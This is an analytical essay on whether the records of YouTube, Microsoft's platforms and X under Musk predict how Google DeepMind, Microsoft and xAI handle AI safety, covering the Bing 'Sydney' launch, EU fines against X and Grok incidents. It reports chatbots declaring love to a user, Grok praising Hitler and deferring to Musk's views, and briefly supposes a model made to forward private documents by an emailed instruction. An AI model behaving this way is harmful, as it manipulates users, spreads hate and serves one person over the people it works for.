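On 25 March 2026 a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and Google negligent over the design of Instagram and YouTube. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old Californian known in court as Kaley, started using YouTube at six. She blamed compulsive use of social media for her depression and anxiety. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that the jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and made Meta responsible for 70%. Google's 30% comes to $1.8 million.

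US law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so Kaley's lawyers focused on how the companies had built their services. They argued that endless scrolling, constant notifications and autoplaying videos made the apps too hard for children to put down. The companies replied that many things affect mental health and pointed to abuse recorded in Kaley's medical history. Her lawyers had to show that social media was a substantial factor in her illness, not that it was the only cause.

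News reports name the losing defendant differently. Michigan Public names Google, while Axios' *Meta and YouTube found negligent in landmark social media addiction trial* uses "YouTube" in its headline and "Google's YouTube" in its text. The choice of name matters for who pays, but it should have little bearing on a forecast. The trial was about YouTube's design, so the verdict is not a finding about Google DeepMind, even when a report calls the defendant "Google".

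Google's spokesman said that the case misunderstood YouTube, and that it was a "responsibly built streaming platform, not a social media site". YouTube distributes videos that its users upload, so the verdict belongs in its platform record whatever Google calls the service. The distinction matters more when considering what caused the harm. Kaley testified that she had craved "likes", compared herself with others and used filters to change her appearance. Harm from those features would count more heavily against a social network than against a video service. But a streaming service can also keep a child watching with automatic play, which has nothing to do with socialising.

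Both companies said they would appeal. If Google wins, the reason will matter to a forecaster. A ruling that federal law protects YouTube's design choices would free Google from paying but wouldn't change the evidence about those choices, whereas a ruling that the evidence didn't support negligence would weaken the record itself.

Even if the verdict stands, some of the conduct is old. Kaley began using YouTube in about 2012, before Google bought DeepMind and before Pichai became Google's chief executive. A forecaster can't learn much about Pichai from the decisions that affected her first years on the site, but might learn more from features that YouTube kept or added later.

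The verdict also doesn't identify which lasting feature of YouTube or Google caused the conduct. Each possible cause has a different implication for Gemini.

| Possible cause of YouTube's design | What must also be true of Gemini | What the verdict would then bear on |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube earns more from advertising when people watch for longer | The app's revenue or its staff's targets depend on longer or more frequent conversations | The Gemini app, but hardly the models that Google sells to businesses |
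| Google's executives put growth ahead of warnings about children | The same executives, or others working under the same rules, approve Gemini's features for young users | The app's age limits, warnings and treatment of distressed users |
| All large consumer apps compete for attention | Chatbot makers face similar competition | Gemini and its rivals alike, so there would be no reason to single out Google |

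The third explanation deserves some weight because YouTube and three competitors faced the same complaint, which suggests that something beyond Google's own culture may have contributed. The jury assigned Meta more of the blame than YouTube. TikTok and Snapchat settled before the trial, though settling is not an admission of fault.

A forecaster would learn most about Google in particular from the second explanation. Kaley's lawyer said in closing that internal documents showed top officials at Meta and Google knew their products were harming young people. But the documents Michigan Public describes in detail came from Meta, and Mark Zuckerberg was the executive questioned about them. Equally specific evidence about Google would show who proposed a feature, who warned against it and who approved it anyway. If the person who approved it now has a say over the Gemini app, the verdict is a good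 reason to examine how the app treats children. The case for expecting the same conduct from Google DeepMind is much weaker if the decision was made entirely within YouTube.

The verdict is almost irrelevant to other parts of the laboratory's work, such as testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Different specialists do that work, and a model's ability to keep a teenager talking has no obvious effect on their results. A critic who sees the verdict as a sign of general carelessness at Google would also need evidence from its other businesses.

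Kaley's case was a test for about 2,000 other lawsuits against social media companies, and some of them may bring out more of Google's internal documents. Any names and approval procedures in those documents would help a forecaster assess Gemini more than the size of any award would.

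## Microsoft: whose conduct it is when the model comes from OpenAI

Google trains Gemini and decides how its own products use it. Microsoft has mostly built products on models that OpenAI trained, so either Microsoft or OpenAI may have caused a fault in a Microsoft chatbot. In May 2026, Nadella testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft that, by investing in OpenAI, Microsoft had been "outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development", GeekWire reports. Microsoft's past conduct is a poor guide to how OpenAI develops a model, but it may be a good guide to what Microsoft does with the finished model.

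### Four layers of decisions

The first layer of an AI product is *training and model testing*. Developers train a model on large amounts of text, fine-tune it on examples of the answers they want, and test what it can do. The company that builds the product then adds *instructions and filters*. The product sends the model hidden instructions with each user's request, and separate programs called classifiers look for harmful content and can block it. The *release decision* determines who gets the product and when. *Monitoring and correction* covers what happens after release, from reading complaints to withdrawing a feature.

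| Layer | Bing's chatbot, February 2023 | Copilot features that use OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, late 2026 | Copilot features that use Microsoft's own models, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and model testing | OpenAI trained the model; both companies tested it | OpenAI or Anthropic | Microsoft |
| Added instructions and filters | Microsoft | Microsoft, on top of the supplier's own safeguards | Microsoft |
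| Release | Microsoft chose the date; the companies had a joint board to review models | The supplier decides when to offer a model, and Microsoft decides when to use it | Microsoft |
| Monitoring and correction | Microsoft limited conversations; OpenAI could retrain the model | Microsoft for the product, the supplier for the model | Microsoft |

A company's record is relevant only to the layers it controls. In 2023, Microsoft's record could provide some evidence about three of the four layers of Bing's chatbot, and OpenAI had some influence on two of those three.

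### The release of Bing's chatbot

Microsoft launched the Bing chatbot on 7 February 2023 as a limited preview and planned to extend it to millions of people within weeks. In its launch announcement, Microsoft credited OpenAI with a new language model, more powerful than ChatGPT and customised for search. Microsoft's own contributions were Prometheus, a collection of techniques for working with that model, and a redesigned search page and browser. Microsoft did not name OpenAI's model until March, when it confirmed that Bing had been running an early version of GPT-4 for five weeks (Fortune, 2023).

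Microsoft had prepared for the launch. According to its own later account, it and OpenAI tested the model by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and a team of experts then tested the whole application the same way in several rounds. Microsoft's *RAI for the new Bing April 2023* (2023) describes the classifiers and other safeguards. A Microsoft researcher who led the project's research on harmful content recalls that a team had already spent eight months on a way to measure fairness-related harms in AI systems.

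These preparations did not prevent an embarrassing start. In a long conversation with Kevin Roose, a columnist at the New York Times, the chatbot told him that its name was Sydney, that it loved him and that he was not happily married. The newspaper put the exchange on its front page. Roose admitted that he had tried to push the system out of its comfort zone, but the public was bound to try the same.

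Microsoft chose when to put GPT-4 into Bing, apparently against OpenAI's advice. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about rushing the integration without further training, according to summaries in Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* and Thurrott's *Report Details Internal Conflicts Over Microsoft’s AI Push*. Thurrott adds that some people inside Microsoft wanted to wait and learn from how customers used ChatGPT. Anyone at OpenAI who spoke to the newspaper had a reason to present their company as the careful one. But Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, openly defended early release, telling Axios in February 2023, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab". NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*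 quotes his remark as an example of testing on the public.

Microsoft also made the first correction. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, suggested that the company might limit the length of conversations. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* soon announced a cap of five exchanges per conversation and 50 per day, because very long sessions could confuse the model. Microsoft soon raised the cap to ten exchanges per conversation and 120 per day, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat limits have been raised to 10 chats per session*. Each company talked about the layer it controlled. While Microsoft was setting limits on its chat product, OpenAI was explaining how human reviewers fine-tune its models and published some of the guidelines they follow, Fortune (2023) reported.

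The cap doesn't show that Microsoft caused the problem, because limiting conversations made the behaviour less likely to appear without changing the model. *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership*, a post on an online forum, points out that Bing did not use the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had already fine-tuned with human feedback. Accounts differ on how much safety training Bing's version had received. If it had received little, both companies contributed, OpenAI by supplying an unfinished model and Microsoft by releasing it to the public.

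### The joint safety board

Formally, OpenAI also had a say in the release. Microsoft (2023) told the British government that the two companies had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose procedures dated from 2021. They had agreed on capability levels at which the board would review a model before it was first released or used in a product. Staff documented for the board the risks they had found and what they had done about them. Microsoft then separately reviewed the product, including its filters.

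Microsoft said the board had reviewed GPT-4, but this doesn't establish that the board approved the February launch or examined the version Bing used.

There is also evidence that Microsoft sometimes bypassed the board. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, which draws on insiders' accounts. According to the summary, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the board's approval, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not tell OpenAI's directors about the test. In winter 2022 Altman also told the directors that the board had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4, but one director, Helen Toner, later learned that it had approved only one of them.

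The Indian test belongs in Microsoft's record because Microsoft ran it. Altman's statement about the enhancements belongs in Altman's record and perhaps OpenAI's. Combining the two into a single story about a careless partnership obscures who did what, which is needed to forecast either company's conduct.

### What Microsoft's record could have predicted

Microsoft had warning of the chatbot's behaviour. It told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using earlier models. Fortune (2023) reported that some users there seem to have met the same kind of behaviour months before Roose did. Microsoft could also have learned from Tay, a chatbot it withdrew from Twitter within a day in 2016 because users had taught it to post racist messages.

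An observer who knew about Tay and the Indian complaints could reasonably have expected the new chatbot to misbehave under pressure from users. Mehdi's attitude to testing gave some reason to expect that Microsoft would release it anyway. All of this evidence came from earlier AI conduct. Microsoft's management of LinkedIn or Xbox would have added little to it, unless the same managers had taken similar risks there.

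The record was less informative about the other layers. Microsoft's work on measuring harms suggested that it would take filters seriously, and it did. But a method for finding unfair treatment of particular groups would not necessarily detect a chatbot that declares its love. The evidence on correction is mixed. Microsoft apparently did not fix the problem before launch in response to the complaints from India, but it limited conversations within days of the front-page story. The difference may be due to publicity or to the much larger number of users.

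Microsoft has since changed its internal controls. In March 2023 it closed its AI Ethics & Society team. Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, said a single team could not meet the company's objectives, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft has a new way to keep ChatGPT ethical*. Critics could fairly see the closure as a loss of independent reviewers. By October 2023 Microsoft was describing a system in which each product group had its own responsible-AI leads, under a council co-chaired by Scott and Brad Smith, the company's president. It was also extending testing by a central team, independent of the product groups, to every generative AI product it classed as high-risk.

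These controls apply to other companies' models too. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) says that in 2024 the company reviewed every flagship model added to its Azure OpenAI cloud service and every release of Phi, its own family of small models. The same reviewers may therefore shape several Microsoft products, whoever trained the model. This favours treating Microsoft as the unit of analysis for filters and release. A case in which the reviewers delayed a product against its managers' wishes would be better evidence.

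### Does the buyer's record matter if the supplier builds the model?

One position is that the buyer's record matters most because the buyer decides what reaches the public. *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership* argues that if OpenAI has to share its models with Microsoft, and Microsoft is less careful, OpenAI's caution hardly matters, because Microsoft decides whether an unsafe model is deployed. The launch of Bing's chatbot fits this argument well, since OpenAI reportedly advised more training and Microsoft went ahead. The post's author later questioned whether Microsoft had full and immediate access to OpenAI's models.

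The opposing position is that the supplier shapes the model and the buyer can only work around its faults. According to an agency report in the Lokmat Times, only a few teams at Microsoft had access to the code and weights of OpenAI's model. Weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model behaves. Most teams had to judge the model by its answers. Even a careful buyer in that position may miss a dangerous ability that the supplier's tests did not find.

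How many harmful answers reach users depends on both companies, because a harmful answer gets through only if the supplier's model produces it and the buyer's filters miss it. If the model gives harmful answers to 2% of risky requests and the filters miss 10% of those answers, users receive 2 harmful answers for every 1,000 risky requests. If a careless buyer's filters miss half of them, users receive 10. Users also receive 10 if the filters still miss only 10% but a careless supplier's model gives harmful answers to 10% of risky requests.

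So neither position is right for every kind of harm. The supplier's testing matters more for faults that nobody has thought to look for, because filters are useless against them, although a cautious buyer can still start with a few users. The buyer's conduct matters more when the harm comes from how it uses the model. For example, OpenAI may train a model well, and Microsoft may then give it access to users' email without checking whether a stranger's message can make it forward private documents. Microsoft's record would be the relevant one for that failure.

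Whose conduct it is also depends on what the supplier hands over. A buyer can choose how much safety training a model gets if it receives the model unfinished, but not if it can only send requests to a finished one. Microsoft is closer to the first position with OpenAI than most companies are, because it has a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property.

### From dependence to in-house models

Nadella worried early about Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI. In an internal email in April 2022, he wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had relied on Microsoft's software for its personal computers, and Microsoft went on to dominate the industry. But Nadella testified that the company could not build separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI, so investing in OpenAI meant taking scarce computing power from Microsoft's own AI teams. He also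 called the result "a massive dependency".

The investment gave Microsoft what the Wall Street Journal called "influence without control". After OpenAI's directors briefly removed Altman in 2023, Nadella objected to two candidates for the board because of their ties to competitors. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom he had suggested, later joined the board. Nadella testified that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them. This is some evidence that Microsoft has influence over who governs OpenAI, but very little evidence that it decides how OpenAI trains or tests a model.

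In October 2025 OpenAI restructured and renegotiated its partnership with Microsoft. The new deal removed the caps on Microsoft's returns from its investment and, according to *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026), freed Microsoft to build competing models. The earlier contract was part of the reason Microsoft had lacked a leading model of its own, so a forecaster should not infer too much from that lack.

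The amendment of April 2026 loosened the ties further. It made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and let OpenAI sell its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue, while OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft are reportedly capped at $38 billion in total. The published terms don't mention the joint safety board, so they leave open whether it still reviews releases.

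These terms give Microsoft mixed incentives. It can replace OpenAI's models wherever its own are cheaper, but ending the revenue share also makes OpenAI's models more profitable to sell. As a major shareholder, Microsoft gains when OpenAI does well, even when OpenAI is competing with Microsoft's own products.

In June 2026 Microsoft announced seven models in its in-house MAI family, including MAI-Thinking-1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering. Wheatley (2026), in *Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models*, reports that it matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at coding in blind tests. By July Microsoft was using MAI models for some features in Excel and Outlook, mainly to save money. Wheatley reports that the switch covered tens of thousands of prompts, while Copilot processes many millions each week. Stan adds that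 OpenAI and Anthropic still handled most of Copilot's traffic.

Microsoft's finances depended on OpenAI even more heavily. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, reports an analysis of Microsoft's filings that tied about 70% of its AI revenue to OpenAI. This gives Microsoft a strong reason to keep the partnership healthy. But the revenue figure doesn't measure how many users' questions OpenAI's models answer, which matters more to a forecaster interested in safety.

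Microsoft's ambitions have since grown. Ali Farhadi, who leads its superintelligence team, described self-sufficiency as a long-term mission in an interview with Foley (*Microsoft 2.5*, 2026). *Microsoft's AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI's* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that in October Microsoft's AI chief told staff the company had trained a model that outperformed OpenAI's flagship with a quarter of the computing power. Microsoft launched seven more models on 17 November, including MAI Code 2, which will contribute to the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, and MAI Cyber 2 Flash, which seems to be for security work (gen-ai.news, *Microsoft launches seven MAI models at Ignite 2026*, 2026).

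Anyone making a forecast about "Microsoft's AI" has to specify which feature they mean, because two buttons in the same program may call models from different companies, and Microsoft can change the supplier without changing the button.

### Which Microsoft platform is comparable?

Microsoft has no direct counterpart to YouTube or X, where huge audiences watch or read what strangers publish. Each of its platforms resembles those sites in some ways, and each is relevant to a different kind of AI product.

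Of Microsoft's platforms, LinkedIn is the closest to a social network. Its members publish posts, follow one another and receive recommendations, and its staff have to deal with fake profiles and scams. But people mostly use it under their real names, in front of colleagues and possible employers, which probably discourages some of the abuse common elsewhere. If LinkedIn's record shows few problems, that may be due as much to its users' caution as to Microsoft's. Roslansky, the LinkedIn executive who reports to Nadella, is a possible link between the platform and Microsoft's AI conduct. That link would matter for Copilot if he helped decide on its releases.

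GitHub, where programmers store and share code, is less like a social network than LinkedIn but closer to Microsoft's AI business. Its staff must decide how to handle malicious code and research tools that attackers could misuse. A coding model raises the same problem when a user asks it to write such a tool. If the same people set both policies, GitHub's record would be a better guide to MAI Code 2 than LinkedIn's, and possibly a better guide than YouTube's record is to Gemini.

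Xbox's record concerns harassment and the protection of children in players' messages and voice chat. This record could help predict how Microsoft would run a talking assistant for young people, but it is of little use for predicting how Microsoft would run a tool for accountants. Xbox conversations are also mostly private and brief, so outsiders have less evidence of how well Microsoft moderates them.

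Bing had the closest link to the 2023 chatbot, because the chatbot was part of it and Mehdi was responsible for search. But Bing hosts little that its users write. Its record also includes conduct towards rivals. In March 2023 Microsoft told companies that licensed Bing's search results not to use them in competing AI products, Thurrott reports, and its new fees led the search engine DuckDuckGo to withdraw an AI assistant. This conduct shows how hard Microsoft competes, but it is little evidence of how carefully the company tests a model.

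A rater who compares all three groups should therefore not credit Microsoft simply for having fewer platform scandals than Google or X. Microsoft may have had fewer because it managed its platforms better, or because less can go wrong in public on the kinds of platforms it ran.

### What Microsoft's own models make testable

When OpenAI trained nearly all the models in Microsoft's products, an outsider could rarely tell which of the two companies was responsible for a fault. Microsoft's in-house models allow a better comparison because the company can now change a product's model and leave the rest of the product much the same.

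Suppose researchers send the same 1,000 risky requests to three systems. ChatGPT gives 20 harmful answers, a Copilot feature running the same OpenAI model gives 50, and the same feature running one of Microsoft's own MAI models gives 55. Switching from ChatGPT to Copilot adds 30 harmful answers, and switching the model adds only 5. In this invented case, Microsoft's instructions and filters would explain more of the increase over ChatGPT than its training does, and its record as a buyer of models would be a good guide to its conduct as a developer. If the MAI version gave 150 harmful answers instead, Microsoft's years of adding filters to OpenAI's models would be a poor guide to how well it trains its own.

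Researchers should compare the models on identical requests, because the tasks Microsoft moves to its own models may be unusually simple. Microsoft moves tasks where its models are cheaper or where customers' data has to stay in a particular place. Researchers also need to know which model answered, so Microsoft would have to disclose the model or let them choose it. They can also test the features that use Anthropic's models. If Copilot shows the same fault with models from OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, the cause is probably in Microsoft's layers.

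Release decisions are harder to test, because nobody can launch the same product twice. But Microsoft can no longer blame a supplier if it releases an MAI model too early. In September 2026 it opened a public consultation on Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026), a code of conduct for these models. Once the code is final, an observer can check whether Microsoft delays a model that doesn't meet it, especially when a competitor has just released a better one.

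## X and xAI: one controlling owner across several companies

Elon Musk has controlled both X and xAI since he founded xAI in 2023, while the companies that own and connect them have kept changing. This makes X the strongest case for attributing a platform record to a person rather than a company.

Musk agreed to buy Twitter in April 2022, tried to back out, and completed the purchase on 27 October after Twitter sued him. The service has since had three successive parent companies.

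| Period | Company at the top of the chain that owned the service | Developer of Grok | Musk's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until 27 October 2022 | Twitter, Inc. | None | Bidder from April 2022 |
| October 2022 to March 2025 | X Holdings Corp. | xAI, a separate company founded in 2023 | Majority shareholder of X Holdings; also controlled xAI |
| March 2025 to February 2026 | X.AI Holdings Corp. | xAI, now a sister company of X | Controlled X.AI Holdings |
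| From February 2026 | SpaceX | xAI, within SpaceX | Chief executive, with about 82.4% of the votes after the 2026 share offering |

Much of this history comes from *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), in which the European Commission fined X. The public text leaves out the size of Musk's stake, but X's Irish subsidiary told the Commission that he "ultimately controls X Holdings Corp." The 82.4% figure comes from SpaceX's prospectus.

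In March 2025 Musk announced that xAI, valued at $80 billion, had acquired X, valued at $33 billion, to combine their "data, models, compute, distribution and talent". Five weeks later X told the Commission that it would continue to operate independently of xAI, and that its Irish company alone would make decisions about the service in the EU. Musk was claiming links through people and resources, while X was denying a link through decision rights.

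Both statements could be true, but each suited its audience. Musk was promoting a merger, and X was answering a regulator that wanted to know who was responsible. Reuters' *EU says it is probing corporate structure of Musk's X* (2025) reports that the Commission was still asking for more information in June. The companies' conduct is better evidence than either statement. X's users could talk to Grok on the platform from late 2023, more than a year before the companies combined, so a forecaster should not date the link from the merger.

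### Does Twitter's record before 2022 belong to X?

Twitter introduced verified accounts in June 2009 to stop people impersonating celebrities. Under Musk, it began selling the checkmark on 9 November 2022 for $7.99 a month.

The Commission was inconsistent about whether Twitter's history counted as X's. When it described the checkmark, it distinguished "the provider of Twitter", which had checked identities, from "the provider of X", which had weakened the checks. But when X argued that its legal duties towards researchers were new and unclear, the Commission replied that the provider of X had "close to two decades of experience" in giving researchers data. Musk had owned X for about three years, so most of that experience was Twitter's.

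The two treatments are compatible if the record is divided into what carried over after the sale and what did not. Knowledge of how to give researchers data could pass to the new owner with Twitter's systems and remaining staff, so X could not easily claim inexperience. The old managers' willingness to spend money on checking identities did not necessarily pass with them. Twitter's years before 2022 therefore show what the service could do, while the years since are better evidence of what its present owner wants from it.

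Twitter's earlier record matters very little for a forecast about Grok, because Musk didn't run Twitter then and xAI didn't exist. It would matter more if the people who made Twitter's safety decisions in those years now made similar ones at xAI.

The Digital Services Act has applied to the service only since 28 August 2023, so the old Twitter's lack of fines under it does not show that it behaved better. X also told the Commission that Twitter's verification scheme had its own shortcomings.

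### How the Commission reached Musk

In July 2024 the Commission considered the provider of X to be Musk together with every company he controlled, a much larger unit than the one it finally held responsible. This unit included SpaceX, xAI, the tunnelling firm The Boring Company and Neuralink, which develops brain implants. X's Irish subsidiary had given the Commission a list of the companies it believed Musk controlled. The list did not include Tesla, although Musk is Tesla's chief executive.

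X objected that most of these companies operated in unrelated markets, and that only the company providing the service could carry out a platform's duties. The Commission addressed its final decision to the Irish company, X Holdings, X.AI Holdings and Musk. It included the parent of the company that develops Grok, but not the developer itself.

The Digital Services Act does not define "provider", so the Commission read the word as covering any economic unit that provides the service, whatever its legal structure. It argued that a subsidiary may only be carrying out its parent's strategic decisions, so an order that bound the subsidiary alone could fail because someone else would have to change the service.

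The Commission considered Musk's position as a shareholder sufficient for control, and also cited company documents, a US court order and his own posts. It did not rely on the presumption of decisive influence that it applied to the parent companies, because Musk was not a sole owner.

Those posts are the most useful part of the decision for a forecaster. On 1 November 2022, five days after buying Twitter, Musk announced "Blue for $8/month". On 25 November he announced the checkmark's return after a pause. In February 2023 he complained that bots were abusing Twitter's free data access and proposed charging for it. The Commission took this as a sign that he was personally involved in the change to data access, which also ended Twitter's free programme for academics.

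These posts connect Musk to two of the three infringements, the checkmark and researchers' access to data, which account for €85 million of the €120 million fine. The Commission cited no similar post about X's advertising archive, which accounts for the other €35 million. Fabbri explains that the archive made users wait three minutes and 20 seconds for every report because the search tool ran exactly 100 two-second checks, however small the report was. An engineer or a middle manager could have chosen that delay without Musk knowing, although an owner can be liable for an infringement he did not decide on.

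### Was Musk fined personally?

Musk complained that the EU had imposed the fine "not just on X, but also on me personally", according to The Independent's *Elon Musk’s X fined €120m by EU over ‘deceptive’ blue ticks*. Three days after the decision, the Commission said he was wrong, according to Brandstätter's (2025) *X will have to pay fine, EU Commission says after Musk criticism*.

In Article 4 of the decision, however, the Commission imposed each fine on the Irish company "jointly and severally with" X Holdings, X.AI Holdings and Musk. Under joint and several liability, a creditor may demand the whole sum from any debtor but can collect it only once. Article 9 lists Musk among the addressees as the natural person who ultimately controls the group.

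The Commission's denial is therefore accurate only in a narrow sense. The Commission did not fine Musk separately, and it treated him as part of the provider of X, not as an individual who had broken the law on his own account. But he is one of the four parties who owe the €120 million. In September 2024, a Commission spokesman had already told AFP that the rules applied whether the party with decisive influence was "a natural or legal person" (Fortune, 2024).

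Musk's other businesses had a limited effect on the size of the fine. The law caps each fine at 6% of the provider's worldwide turnover, and the Commission held that this meant the turnover of the whole economic unit Musk ultimately controlled. X supplied figures only for X Holdings. The Commission then set fines below 6% of X Holdings' turnover alone, so their lawfulness didn't depend on the larger figure. It did cite the unit's size as a reason the fine had to be large enough to deter. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) describes the fine as lower than expected.

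### X.AI Holdings' challenge

All four addressees challenged the fine at the EU's General Court in February 2026. According to *X challenges €120m Digital Services Act fine at EU court* (Brandstätter and Crofts, 2026), Musk and X.AI Holdings each brought a case, and the Irish company and X Holdings jointly brought a third.

X.AI Holdings' case, T-120/26, bears most directly on the unit of analysis. EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026) summarises its eight pleas. The company argues that the single economic entity doctrine does not apply to the Digital Services Act because the legislature never said that it did. It also argues that, even if the doctrine applies, the Commission failed to show that Musk and the three companies formed such an entity. It adds that holding one legal person responsible for another is unlawful unless someone has misused the corporate form.

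X.AI Holdings also pleads that the Commission fined it for a period before its incorporation. The Commission dated the infringements from 28 August 2023 and found that they lasted at least 27 months. X.AI Holdings became X's ultimate parent company on 28 March 2025, so it did not own the service for the first 19 of those months. The company also complains that the Commission never sent it the objections before deciding. This complaint has some factual basis, since the Commission had addressed its preliminary findings of July 2024 to X Holdings, Musk and the Irish company.

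The Court may still rule for the Commission, because a new parent company can be held legally responsible for a business it has acquired. For prediction, though, X.AI Holdings is right about those 19 months, because it did not yet own X and so could not have shown how it would run the service. Musk controlled X for the whole period, so all 19 months count as part of his record.

If the Court removes Musk from the decision because the Commission misread the word "provider", his posts about the checkmark will be just as informative as before.

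X had relied on *Sumal*, the truck-cartel case in which a claimant had to connect a subsidiary's business with its parent's infringement. The Commission answered that this connection is required only when liability passes down from a parent to a subsidiary, not when it passes up. A critic who argues from X to Grok goes up from X to Musk and then down to xAI. The Commission's reasoning supports the first step. For the second, the critic still has to show that Musk makes similar decisions at xAI.

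In September 2026 the United States applied to join the cases on X's side. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) objects that the Commission looked behind the corporate structure to reach a shareholder, and drew in unrelated American companies he owned. The objection about unrelated companies fits the Commission's July 2024 position better than it fits the final list of addressees, though the passage on turnover still refers to everything in the unit under Musk's control. Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, report that the Commission said it was ready to defend its decision. The Court has not previously considered a challenge to enforcement of the Act, so neither side has much precedent.

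X's record since the decision includes some compliance. In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan for correcting violations, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). The decision required such a plan to cover the advertising archive and researchers' access. A fair record has to include the plan, although its approval does not show that X has carried it out.

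The Commission is also investigating the sexualised images that X's users made with Grok in late 2025 and early 2026. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) calls the investigation a stress test for the Act. If the General Court narrows the meaning of "provider", the Commission may have fewer parties to hold responsible in that investigation too.

### What changed when the owner did

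The person-level claim is that Musk's temperament, aims or power explain X's conduct and will have similar effects at xAI. The timing of checkmark sales supports the part about X. X began selling the checkmark 13 days after Musk took over, and impersonators immediately bought it to pose as LeBron James, the drug company Eli Lilly and others. Gradual causes, such as declining advertising or staff losses, would not explain such an abrupt change.

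X paused sales after two days and brought the checkmark back a month later with some safeguards, including a verified phone number and a minimum account age of 90 days. A hasty launch, public embarrassment and a quick partial repair also describe some of Grok's history. But they describe the launch of Bing's chatbot too, and Musk had no part in that, so the pattern alone is weak evidence about him.

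Other things changed at X along with its owner. By Musk's own account, X had $12 billion of debt in March 2025, and another owner with that much to repay might also have sold the checkmark. If debt was the cause, we should expect similar behaviour from xAI only if it is under similar financial pressure.

Musk dismissed about half of Twitter's employees in November 2022, and a smaller staff would have found it harder to check identities or answer researchers. Because he ordered the cuts, their effects should count as part of his influence on the service. But the cuts do not show whether xAI's safety staff are equally overstretched, so a forecaster needs to check that separately.

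Linda Yaccarino, rather than Musk, was X's chief executive from June 2023 to July 2025, which was most of the period that the Commission examined. The practices that Musk had announced continued under her, which could mean that he still insisted on them or that she and her staff had adopted them. At xAI, Musk was chief executive himself, which gave him more direct authority over releases than his ownership of X did.

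### Who decided in two Grok episodes

At about 11 p.m. California time on 7 July 2025, an xAI engineer accidentally changed the live code behind Grok's account on X. According to *MechaHitler*, a video by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and warns about AI risks, Grok then began receiving a shelved version of its hidden instructions. It praised Hitler, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler" until xAI switched off its written replies about 16 hours later.

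Musk did not make that change, and no one seems to have intended it. The immediate cause was an employee's mistake, and the length of the episode suggests poor internal controls. xAI was supposed to have a team monitoring Grok around the clock, but nobody there noticed the problem until the next morning.

Musk's influence is easier to see in the months before. He had founded xAI partly to build a chatbot free of what he considered left-wing bias, and his staff had several times edited Grok's instructions in ways that suited his views or protected his reputation. That same weekend they had told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. 80,000 Hours argues that xAI kept choosing the quickest and shallowest fix, since new instructions are much cheaper than retraining a model.

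This pattern is suggestive, but it doesn't establish that Musk ordered any particular edit. Employees who know what an owner wants can act on it without an instruction. In that case, Musk would still be part of the cause, and the behaviour would probably continue as long as he was in charge, but a forecaster who looked only for his written orders would miss his influence.

Grok can also defer to Musk without anyone deciding that it should. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) describes how Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions before answering some political questions. xAI explained that the model, when asked for its opinion, reasoned that it had none and looked up what the company or Musk had said. If that explanation is right, these answers are evidence of inadequate testing and only weak evidence of what Musk instructed.

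The second episode is the release of Grok 4, also in July 2025. Leading developers usually release a new model with a system card, a report on the model's abilities, dangers and testing. xAI released Grok 4 without one, although at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 it had committed to being open about its models' abilities and risks. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. xAI's report, which it called a model card, is dated 20 August, about six weeks after the release.

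It isn't public who chose to release the model before the report. Musk headed the company and could have insisted on waiting, so the late report belongs in his record, at least as something he allowed.

The late report is also the closest match between X's platform record and xAI's AI conduct. Fabbri reports that X had approved no researcher's application for data before 26 January 2024 and had rejected 95.8% of applications as of May that year. Both companies were slow to give outsiders the means to check their work, which is a narrower and better-supported description than "careless about safety". But Google and OpenAI had also released models before publishing their reports, so the delay does little to distinguish xAI. A shared legal or policy department could also produce this match without Musk's involvement, particularly after the two companies came under one parent.

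Former xAI employees have reportedly described pressure from Musk as a reason for Grok's weaker safeguards. Their testimony is relevant because it concerns who wanted what inside the company. It would be strongest if several people independently described the same meeting, or if messages from the time confirmed it. But employees who left unhappily may remember an owner's part in a decision more readily than their own.

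### Musk's warnings about AI

Taken alone, Musk's public statements support the opposite forecast, that xAI would be among the most careful developers. He has called AI an existential threat since 2014 and has campaigned for stricter regulation.

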